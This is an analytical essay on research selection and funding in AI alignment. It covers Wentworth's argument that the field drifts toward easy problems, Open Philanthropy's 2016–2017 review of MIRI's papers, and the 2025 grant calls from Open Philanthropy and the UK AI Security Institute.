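In Wentworth's model of selection, two computer science graduates each get a short grant or a place on a training programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. He produces some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and carries on. Anyone can see that he has made progress on something, though it is hard to measure whether he has made human survival more likely, and his funders keep paying him.

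A field can fill up with people like Bob even if just as many people start out like Alice. Suppose 50 newcomers begin on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave each year. After three years, about 6 people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so 85 per cent of those left work on easy problems. The numbers are invented, but the shift doesn't require anyone to prefer easy problems or misjudge anyone's work.

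Alice leaves by her own decision, without a funder pushing her out. Wentworth adds that she might instead burn out, or funders might correctly see that she has no outputs and stop paying her. Those funders would be acting much like the unbiased judge in the earlier model, so nothing in the story suggests that they weigh the evidence wrongly.

Wentworth also accepts that, under this model, the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. The same process would happen whether or not neglecting the hard problems was a mistake, so the model can't support the premise that neglecting them is a mistake.

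One researcher objected to the example itself, and thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice's problem was intractable and that Bob's work led nowhere. The theoretical objections to both lines of research concern worst cases, and don't rule out a messy combination of partial solutions. The researcher argued that people sometimes decide gradual improvement is impossible because they stopped at the first apparent obstacle. If so, Alice gave up too soon and Bob may be making useful progress.

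Leo Gao objected more broadly, arguing that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building artificial general intelligence, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which alignment work becomes popular, not about the amount of poor work. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and almost nobody at first noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow.

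Gao's history shows that a field can progress despite poor judges, but AI developers had a way to correct the mistake. They could build larger models and see them do better on tasks people cared about. If alignment researchers neglect a sound idea about controlling superhuman systems, they may not find out until such a system exists.

A few researchers described feeling pressure to produce visible results. One thought that almost all junior researchers had an incentive to keep churning out papers for longer than they should. This researcher had recently stopped, and would have stopped sooner if short-term grants hadn't made visible progress important. Another had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and unfunded, and had burned out each time. Someone replying from the MATS side agreed that participants shouldn't feel pushed into competitive grant applications so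 early in their careers, and favoured one or two years of unconditional funding for some of them.

These commenters chose to respond to the essay, so their comments can't show how common the pressure is. But the one who described short-term grants reported firsthand that a funding schedule kept them on visible work longer than they thought best, which a headcount could not reveal.

Wentworth treats the AI companies as a special case of selection, in which a chief executive who wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence tends to endorse whichever safety thinker's views are easiest to reconcile with racing. Kwa, who disliked most of the essay, agreed that companies have such incentives. But this is not an example of evaluability bias, because the executive is choosing a convenient conclusion, which could come from a philosophical essay as easily as from a benchmark.

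### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth didn't think selection explained everything, because he also saw individual newcomers drifting toward easy problems. His example is Carol, who also studies how to elicit latent knowledge. She notices that someone or something could tamper with the sensors people rely on to detect problems, which would leave them with no feedback to learn from. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she considers the real problem. But within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start, so she turns back to something easier and only later comes up with a reason for doing so.

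No employer, funder or reviewer has seen any of this, so better evaluation wouldn't prevent it. A funder with perfect judgement could refuse to pay for Carol's easier project, but that wouldn't give her an idea about the harder one.

Real cases may be less clear. One commenter doubted that people flinch in this way, since a researcher who points out an important new difficulty usually earns respect. Another insisted that they do, recalling that five years earlier people had more or less admitted that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else and see whether they could get it funded. But this differs from Carol's flinching, because these people had seen that the problems were hard and then decided what to work on based on what funders and colleagues would reward.

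Wentworth expects anyone who flinches from the harder problems to find a rationalisation, and to find another if argued out of the first. One of his examples is the belief that work on easier problems will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder ones. Carlsmith holds a version of this view and has defended it at length. The view may be mistaken, but calling it a rationalisation doesn't show that. Under Wentworth's model, researchers also can't prove that they hold it for good reasons.

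He made a more useful argument in the comments. When he explains to people why their research falls short, they usually accept the difficulty but say their work could still be part of a larger solution. He answers that fitting into a solution whose other parts are unknown is itself a demanding requirement, which they have done nothing to meet. A researcher can respond by describing what the other parts might be and how their own work would fit with them.

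About a year later, LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, invited its users to review posts from 2024. Kwa gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of −4. He thought most of it was a complaint from someone who likes physics-style approaches that the average alignment researcher has different taste. Another reviewer gave it +4 because its accounts of streetlighting and flinching seemed insightful on a second reading. The reviewer's main reservation was that people can also do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and taste, without working backwards from the problem they hope to solve. The essay is itself conceptual work in Carlsmith's sense, and two informed readers disagreed about whether it had done more good than harm.

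### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of the field's focus on easy problems. He believed that effective altruism student clubs had been the main way into alignment in recent years, and that they mostly brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lacked the skill to get started on the hard problems. He favored recruiting people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He later explained that he had in mind physicists' wide knowledge of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence. In his experience, people usually get started on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that worked there.

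MATS's own figures show that Wentworth was wrong to suggest that undergraduates fill the training programmes. Only about 20 per cent of participants in its previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. In its latest round, student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wentworth could still be partly right about where people start, because someone who applied on a friend's recommendation may have first heard about alignment at a student club.

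Wentworth bases his claim that physicists would do better on his own experience with them, including the people he met at ILIAD, who he says tend to see footholds where others see a wall. One reader asked whether physics postdocs make progress or just stare at the wall for longer, and whether anything had come out of ILIAD in the months since. Bob also feels that he is making progress, and Wentworth doesn't explain how an outsider could tell a physicist's foothold from one of Bob's results.

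If the physicists succeeded, existing funders could reward their results without changing how they judge work, but only if the results arrived before the grant ran out. One commenter observed that Einstein spent about ten years developing an early inkling into a theory, and argued that this kind of work requires a willingness to stay confused for a long time. Another agreed, but pointed out that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work is unintelligible to outsiders for years, and offered no solution.

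The other half of the remedy comes closer to changing evaluation. Wentworth wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, where their peers would encourage progress on the hard problems. Replacing the evaluators improves evaluation only if the new ones can judge something that the old ones can't. Physicists could check each other's mathematics more reliably than most grant officers, but their training wouldn't help them much in deciding whether a theorem matters for a real AI system. The new community might even develop its own evaluability bias toward elegant mathematics, which its members could judge easily. They would probably agree with each other more often than today's reviewers do, but partly because they had joined with the same view of the hard problem.

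Kosoy's history of MIRI suggests that this risk is real. She regards the broad goals of agent foundations as essential to any serious approach to alignment and credits MIRI with solid contributions, but she thinks it was something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research. Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, argued that researchers benefit from having to convince outsiders because they often have to turn an idea into an experiment or a working model to do so, which is one of the main ways to discover that they have been fooling themselves.

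A separate community would also need money, presumably much of it from outside funders, who would have to decide how far to trust its members' opinions of one another.

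## Open Philanthropy's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016–2017

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker launched by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to make this kind of decision about MIRI in 2016. MIRI had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, but it had only switched to full-time technical research in 2013, mostly on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy found this research especially hard to evaluate because MIRI worked outside mainstream academia and its research often fit no academic subfield, so few people clearly had the right background to judge it.

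### How the review worked

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional researchers might contribute, so it asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its advisers. Three of the five were finished papers, one was a draft, and nobody had yet written up the fifth.

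Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, particularly how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

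Open Philanthropy assessed the papers' technical achievement separately from their relevance. It asked the external reviewers whether the results were sound, new, hard to obtain and significant for the theory of reasoning with limited computation. It asked the advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda, and to what extent more work of this kind would reduce the risk from AI.

The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential. MIRI considered it more impressive than its earlier papers, but only Christiano and Dewey saw a presentation of it, so no external reviewer assessed it.

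### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Four of the five pieces dealt with logical uncertainty. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer explains the problem using a distant digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Ordinary probability theory puts the chance that this digit is 7 at either 0 or 1, because the digit is already fixed. But someone who had to bet would put it at about one in ten, and would want the chances of the ten possible digits to add up to 1.

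The reviewer was discussing MIRI's paper *Inductive Coherence*, which sets a standard for programs that assign such probabilities and revise them as they get more time to compute. The probabilities must eventually settle and must respect known logical relations along the way. For example, if the program has established that two statements can't both be true, it must not give them probabilities that add up to more than 1, even before it has determined which is true. MIRI's researchers proved that a program can meet this standard, although their program would be far too slow to use.

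Another paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, was about learning from patterns when some answers take a very long time to arrive. A program that has seen many digits of pi should come to treat all ten digits as equally likely, even without a proof that they are.

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), he explained that MIRI cared about the relationship between them. The simple way to make a program respect logical relations turned out to conflict with the simple way to make it learn patterns.

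### Progress and relevance

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper that impressed its reviewers and another that divided them. It compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done in that time. The comparison covered only the reviewed work, and MIRI had released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

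The online-learning paper got the harshest reviews. One external reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right background would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. The second reviewer also found gaps in MIRI's proofs. Soares conceded the proof was a bit lax, and MIRI published clarifications. He later said MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week, so the two sides largely agreed about how hard the proof was.

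The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought it could help but that progress would be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to AI that transformed society within 20 years. That scenario looks more likely now than it did in 2016, since developers still build their most capable systems with deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the research's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could have significant value.

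*Inductive Coherence* offers guarantees about what a program will do eventually, but a real system has to act after a limited time. An adviser who reviewed the paper for Open Philanthropy concluded that its value would have to lie in conceptual insight. The adviser was not very optimistic about that, but thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result. As an example of better research, the adviser named double Q-learning, which corrects a common training algorithm's tendency to overestimate the value of actions and had improved performance in tests.

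The adviser preferred a method with a measured improvement on the grounds that safety depends on whether a particular system behaves reasonably, not on what happens in the limit. This preference might look like evaluability bias, but the stated reason is a judgement about relevance, and it could be correct.

### The paper on machine-checked proof

The paper that impressed its reviewers was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had presented it in 2015 at a conference on interactive theorem proving, the use of software to build and check mathematical proofs. They wanted a program to reason about other programs that check proofs, as it might need to do before installing a new version of itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent very general logical systems from proving their own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this with a series of levels,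 in which each level can prove the one below it consistent by making a slightly stronger mathematical assumption. They built a prototype in HOL, an established logic for theorem-proving software.

The external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but said they weren't well qualified to judge.

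This is probably partly because there was a community of people who could judge the work. The external reviewer could compare the paper with several named projects, pick out what was new, and estimate how rare the necessary skills were. Kumar was a major contributor to HOL and knew what specialists would expect.

But the online-learning paper was also on a subject that already had experts. One of its reviewers listed nine related papers and theses and complained that MIRI had reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation. Experts in an established field seem able to judge work more confidently, whether favorably or unfavorably, which would mean less shrinkage in the earlier model.

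The contrast is based on very few opinions. Open Philanthropy got only one external review of the HOL paper because it had so much difficulty finding a qualified reviewer. Soares thought the online-learning paper barely fitted its supposed field, because MIRI needed a different kind of guarantee from the usual one.

The two advisers who reviewed the HOL paper were also much less enthusiastic about its relevance, and they disagreed about it in a way that expertise in theorem proving couldn't settle. One considered it about as promising as other proposals for AI safety research. The other considered it less promising than usual because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

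### If the reviewers were always going to be unimpressed

Before the reviews began, MIRI predicted that the reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. It thought this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares also estimated the chance that external reviewers would consider each paper good.

| Paper | Chance of "good" | Reception |
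|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Apparently correct, but not very interesting |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | An important milestone |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, and little that was new |

Soares correctly predicted the general reception and some of the complaints, including the one about ignoring standard methods in online learning. He did not expect the HOL paper to do best, but his numbers implied about an even chance that reviewers would consider at least one of the papers good, if the four verdicts were independent.

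The reviewers would also have been unimpressed by weak work, so an accurate forecast of their reaction doesn't show that they couldn't recognise progress. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that MIRI has made real progress, and expects reviewers to be unimpressed 95 per cent of the time if it hasn't. If they would also be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time when it has, a poor review lowers the funder's estimate only to 49 per cent. If that figure is only 50 per cent, the estimate falls to 34 per cent.

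So if MIRI was right about the reviewers, their lack of enthusiasm was almost no evidence about its progress. Their reviews could still show whether the proofs were sound and how hard they were to produce, and Soares accepted much of what the reviewers said about both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had given a reason why reviewers might miss real progress. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, and believed that reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would feel they could have come up with those techniques themselves. He regarded a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, judging a result by how long a graduate student would need to produce it could penalise the best work. But worthless ideas can be simple too, so a funder who agreed with him would still need another way to identify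 the good ones.

Soares later blamed part of the outcome on a misunderstanding about what MIRI had submitted. One of the results it first proposed was the conflict between the two papers on logical uncertainty, but the reviewers assessed each paper separately. He had meant his low predictions as a warning that these papers contained little evidence about MIRI's technical output. By his account, Open Philanthropy's staff understood him to mean only that they would learn little from the external reviews, and gave considerable weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers. MIRI had also submitted a paper on game theory that he thought had at least a 40 per cent chance of impressing external reviewers, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

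Soares thought that he had also handled the conversations with Dewey badly. They had discussed questions such as which specific failure would occur if programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer these directly instead of explaining that MIRI mostly didn't choose problems by looking for specific failures. When Dewey wrote up what he had understood so far, Soares found that Dewey had taken many ideas quite differently from how Soares thought he had explained them.

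One critic thought weak research explained the reviews much better than misunderstanding did. Because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, the critic struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. The reviews give this view some support. The adviser who was unsure about *Inductive Coherence* had noticed that MIRI was finding its two ideas of good reasoning hard to reconcile, and could imagine this leading to something more exciting. So at least one adviser had seen the point Soares cared about and still wasn't very optimistic.

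### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Dewey published a longer assessment of the part of agent foundations that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. The argument for this research he found most compelling was a simple one, that developers who don't understand how an advanced AI system should reason will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case, but Dewey found the results less persuasive.

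He gave this research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after taking other approaches into account.

Much of his doubt was about whether the theory would apply to real systems. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which might leave little for MIRI's theory to add. A funder could raise both objections even to a research programme that was easy to evaluate.

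Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers strongly supported the work, even among those who took the risks seriously. This is weaker evidence, because those researchers might share a bias toward work they can easily judge. Dewey recognised this problem. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because he had talked to a few philosophers who had examined it seriously. Yet it had won few advocates among professional philosophers, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He knew of no similar group of informed supporters for the research on reasoning, and he believed that his advisers' doubts came mostly from their technical knowledge and research taste.

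Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect each theoretical problem to correspond to one particular failure. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to cope with logical uncertainty, so he expected a good theory of it to help in many ways, much as Bayesian ideas are useful in machine learning.

Dewey still wanted someone to fund the research, even with a 10 per cent chance that it would matter. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a large difference if the research did prove important. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether it would.

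### The two grants

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because it had doubts about MIRI's research, it instead gave $500,000 for one year, when MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million.

Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. One reason it gave for paying anything was its uncertainty about its own assessment. Qualified judges were hard to find, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially since MIRI was less likely than most groups to attract traditional funders. Open Philanthropy counted the difficulty of judging the work partly in MIRI's favour, whereas a funder with the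 fixed penalty in the earlier model would have counted it against MIRI.

Much of the case for the grant rested on reasons other than MIRI's papers. MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI systems the right values, had helped other researchers get started, and was beginning a second research agenda closer to machine learning. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's senior staff deserved some compensation because they had spent so much time on the review. The grant was about the size Open Philanthropy expected to give well-regarded academics, but it said it didn't value MIRI's research alone that highly.

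Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To win further support, MIRI would probably need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of its theory, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. That gave MIRI a reason to shift toward work that outsiders could judge, although MIRI could also meet the condition by explaining its existing theory better.

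The published doubts may also have affected other donors. MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser brought in about $589,000, short of its $750,000 target. Soares worried that some donors might have held back because of the review, or because they expected Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's costs. Later donations made up the shortfall.

That September, MIRI released the full version of the fifth result, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which described a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compared the idea to a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the program's probability is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share. Roughly,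 the program reasons well if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits.

Suppose the program kept pricing the claim that the next digit of pi is 7 at 50 cents. A trader could sell share after share and pay out on only about one in ten, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. If two statements can't both be true but their prices add up to more than $1, a trader can sell a share in each at a guaranteed profit. The same rule makes the program learn patterns and keep its prices consistent with logical relations, while the simpler methods in the two earlier papers couldn't do both.

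MIRI (2016) argued that those papers had led directly to logical induction, and so were more important than the reviewers had thought. MIRI acknowledged that it might have explained the papers poorly, or that their importance might have been inherently hard to judge from the papers alone. The reviewers could still have been right that each paper's result was minor.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, increasing its support sooner than it had expected. This was by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The critic who had blamed the 2016 verdict on weak research had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of the research would not be more favourable. He conceded the bet.

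The decision resulted largely from one machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation both in the wider field and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It had also made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

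After weighing its advisers' views, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. This is compatible with Dewey's figure of 10 per cent.

One expert's enthusiasm can be good evidence. In the example above, a favourable review has a 10 per cent chance if the research made real progress and a 5 per cent chance if it did not, so it would raise the funder's estimate of the probability of real progress from 50 to 67 per cent. The review would be much weaker evidence if the funder had searched for an admirer, because if 20 experts read a weak paper and each had a 5 per cent chance of admiring it, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. Open Philanthropy had already consulted four advisers and eight external reviewers about MIRI's work, though most of them had not reviewed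 this result.

Open Philanthropy treated the new review mainly as evidence of technical quality. It raised its annual support to two and a half times the earlier amount, though its explanation of the grant contained no new argument that logical induction would make AI safer. This could be a mild case of evaluability bias, but the increase was also a reasonable bet, because people who have produced one excellent result are probably more likely to produce another that matters.

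### Correction or discount

The 2016 decision is poor evidence of evaluability bias. Open Philanthropy assessed relevance separately, spent a great deal of time on it, and had good reasons to doubt the agenda that would have applied equally to measurable work. It then gave MIRI more money than its opinion of the research alone would have justified, partly because it distrusted that opinion.

It is harder to know whether the review corrected enough for evaluability bias. A fair test would compare MIRI's work with a measurable agenda that the advisers considered equally unlikely to matter, but the review included no such agenda. The advisers also shared a belief that safety research works best when it stays close to current machine learning. If they were wrong, further review by the same people would not have revealed the mistake.

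The review also took a lot of staff time. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had spent several times as much staff time on it as charities typically spend when GiveWell pays them to take part in an evaluation. An independent researcher asking for a few months' salary could not expect a programme officer to spend 100 hours on the application.

### Later verdicts

Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019. It saw the basic advantages and drawbacks much as it had before, so logical induction had not changed its view of the whole agenda by then.

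MIRI, which ended its technical work in 2024, now uses its website to urge people not to accept the creation of superintelligence.

That doesn't show that the reviewers had judged the mathematics correctly. A group might give up on a theory because the theory has failed, or because the group expects dangerous AI to arrive before anyone can finish it. In the second case, the advisers would have been right in 2016 that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning advanced quickly, even if they had underrated its quality.

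## How grant programmes of 2025 and 2026 select theoretical and conceptual proposals

In 2016, one Open Philanthropy officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. Most researchers instead apply through open calls, where a small staff reads hundreds of short proposals. A theoretical or conceptual idea can fail there because the funder discourages the topic and nobody writes the proposal, or because reviewers mark the proposal down. Two large calls in 2025 treated theory quite differently in the topics they encouraged, and outsiders can see very little of how reviewers judged the proposals.

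### Open Philanthropy's starred and discouraged topics

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025). That was much more than the roughly $12 million that Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated it had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. The call was also broader than Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed in January 2022 and asked for projects that worked with deep learning systems.

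Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas, 17 of them experimental, going by the main kind of work each description asks for. It starred eight favourites and put a dagger beside three areas for which it would set a high bar: conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, "moonshots" (entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence), and more transparent model architectures. It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid those three. A researcher with one conceptual idea and one experimental idea therefore had a good reason to submit only the experimental one, in which case reviewers would never compare the two.

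Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, gives two reasons for the high bar on conceptual work. One is that the topic has had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". The other is that Open Philanthropy might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from ones that missed the point. Only the second reason concerns evaluability, since Open Philanthropy there admits that its evidence would be noisy.

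In the earlier model, fair and biased funders both set a higher bar for noisy work, so the wording doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy was fair or biased.

The third discouraged topic, transparent architectures, is some evidence against a simple preference for measurable work. Open Philanthropy gave the same two reasons for its high bar on this topic, in almost the same words. Yet applicants had to plan to build a language model at least as capable as a small existing one and then check whether it was easier to interpret, a result that an outsider could judge fairly easily. Open Philanthropy seems to have been discouraging topics that its staff didn't know well or thought intractable, whether or not they produced measurements.

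Open Philanthropy's requirements for applicants depended on the topic. Applicants writing about the risks from AI needed to engage deeply with existing arguments and have a record of clear writing, but they did not need to run an experiment. Suggested questions included how likely dangerous misalignment is to arise by itself, and when people could verify alignment research done by AI systems. Open Philanthropy also invited foundational work on agency, the topic closest to agent foundations. Applicants for this work needed a strong record in philosophically difficult fields, and Open Philanthropy preferred that they connect their ideas to experiments wherever possible.

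Open Philanthropy set a stricter condition for theorists in one unmarked area, the mathematical study of inductive biases, which are the tendencies that lead training to produce some solutions rather than others. Applicants had to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. Open Philanthropy thought experiments were usually a more sensible way to learn about current models, but it accepted that no experiment can cover every possible input and that theory may become more necessary as models improve.

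The starred area that suited theorists best was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. Even there, Open Philanthropy preferred settings where researchers could also find the true probability by brute force and compare it with their estimate. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it also means that reviewers could eventually check work on Open Philanthropy's favourite theoretical topic against a number.

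### Theory in the UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI deliberately concentrated on areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first five are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory, while benchmark design is ninth.

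UK AISI told applicants who asked that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies. Nearly half of its eleven research areas are mainly mathematical, which supports this. None is philosophy or conceptual work on the risks from AI, although UK AISI said it would accept non-technical applications that fitted its priorities.

One reason may be that UK AISI's advisers value proof. Two of the seven experts whose statements it published, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised its pursuit of provable guarantees. Reviewers of a proposal to prove something have no proof to check yet, but they can expect one later and can look at the applicant's earlier theorems. They can do neither when someone proposes a new way to think about deception by AI systems.

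For the Alignment Project, UK AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to pass all five, so high relevance could not make up for failing on actionability. For actionability, UK AISI asked for clear, tangible outputs and a way for others to use the findings in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. UK AISI also told applicants there to consider the needs of industry or regulators.

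A theorist can meet these conditions, since UK AISI counted a research paper as an acceptable output. The conditions are harder to meet for someone who suspects that a central concept is confused and wants a year to find out why. That person can promise to write a paper, but can't honestly say what it will contain or which company will use it.

| | Open Philanthropy | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | 300 words | Up to 1,200 words on the problem, deliverables and budget |
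| Planned first reply | Within two weeks | About a week after the deadline |
| Reviewers | Its own grant evaluators | Research sponsors first, then an independent panel and a selection board |
| Usual grant | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Usual length | Six months to two years for a single project | Four to six months if UK AISI pays directly, otherwise six months to two years |
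| Payment | No milestone terms in the call | Monthly in arrears, after milestone reports |

The terms of payment also favour work with predictable stages. UK AISI said the funders might stop paying a team that could not finish its project, or ask for part of the money back, unless the team had valid reasons. Someone like Wentworth's Alice, who rightly gave up on a hard problem, could keep her grant only if officials accepted her discovery as a valid reason.

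Other parts of the process should help proposals that are hard to judge. Each shortlisted applicant spent several weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, who then took no part in the final assessment. Regular conversations with a sponsor might catch early on the kind of misunderstanding Soares described in the MIRI review. But most applicants were rejected at the first stage, before they could get this help.

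### Why funders define directions

Reading time is one constraint on how programmes select proposals. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. One reviewer spending an hour on each would need about 20 working weeks for a first reading. At 100 hours each, the time Daniel Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda, the same reviewer would need more than 40 years. A list of topics saves time because the funder chooses the problems once, then judges only whether each proposal is a good attempt at one of them.

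Evaluators' expertise also affects selection. Open Philanthropy said its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and that these weren't necessarily the most important areas. Reviewers make fewer mistakes in subjects they know, so this bias probably improves the choice of projects within the starred areas. It can also perpetuate itself. If few conceptual researchers apply, the funder has little reason to hire someone who can judge their proposals, and next year's list will have the same gap.

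UK AISI also used its list to attract contributors from many fields, so *Our priority research areas* presents the agenda as questions for particular disciplines. An economist who has never read about alignment can start much more easily from a stated problem in game theory than from an invitation to think about superintelligence.

Accountability probably explains the milestones and reports. The Alignment Project spends public money alongside money from other backers, each of which could score applications by its own criteria. An official can show a minister or a donor a list of finished outputs, but would struggle to defend a year that a good researcher spent discovering what they didn't understand. Open Philanthropy answers to far fewer donors and offered more flexible support, including start-up money for new academic labs and general funding for existing research organisations. An organisation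 with general funding can give someone time for conceptual work without specifying the result in advance.

### What the list of awards can show

The Alignment Project announced its first awards in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 proposals, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7 per cent of the proposals. Roughly 95 per cent of the rejections therefore came at the first stage, based on a short expression of interest. New partners had raised the total available to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now gives the first-round total as over £27 million awarded, an average of up to about £450,000 per project.

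The announcement lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields, but doesn't give the number of winners in each. It describes three projects as examples. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues will use economic theory to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system designed to be safe, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

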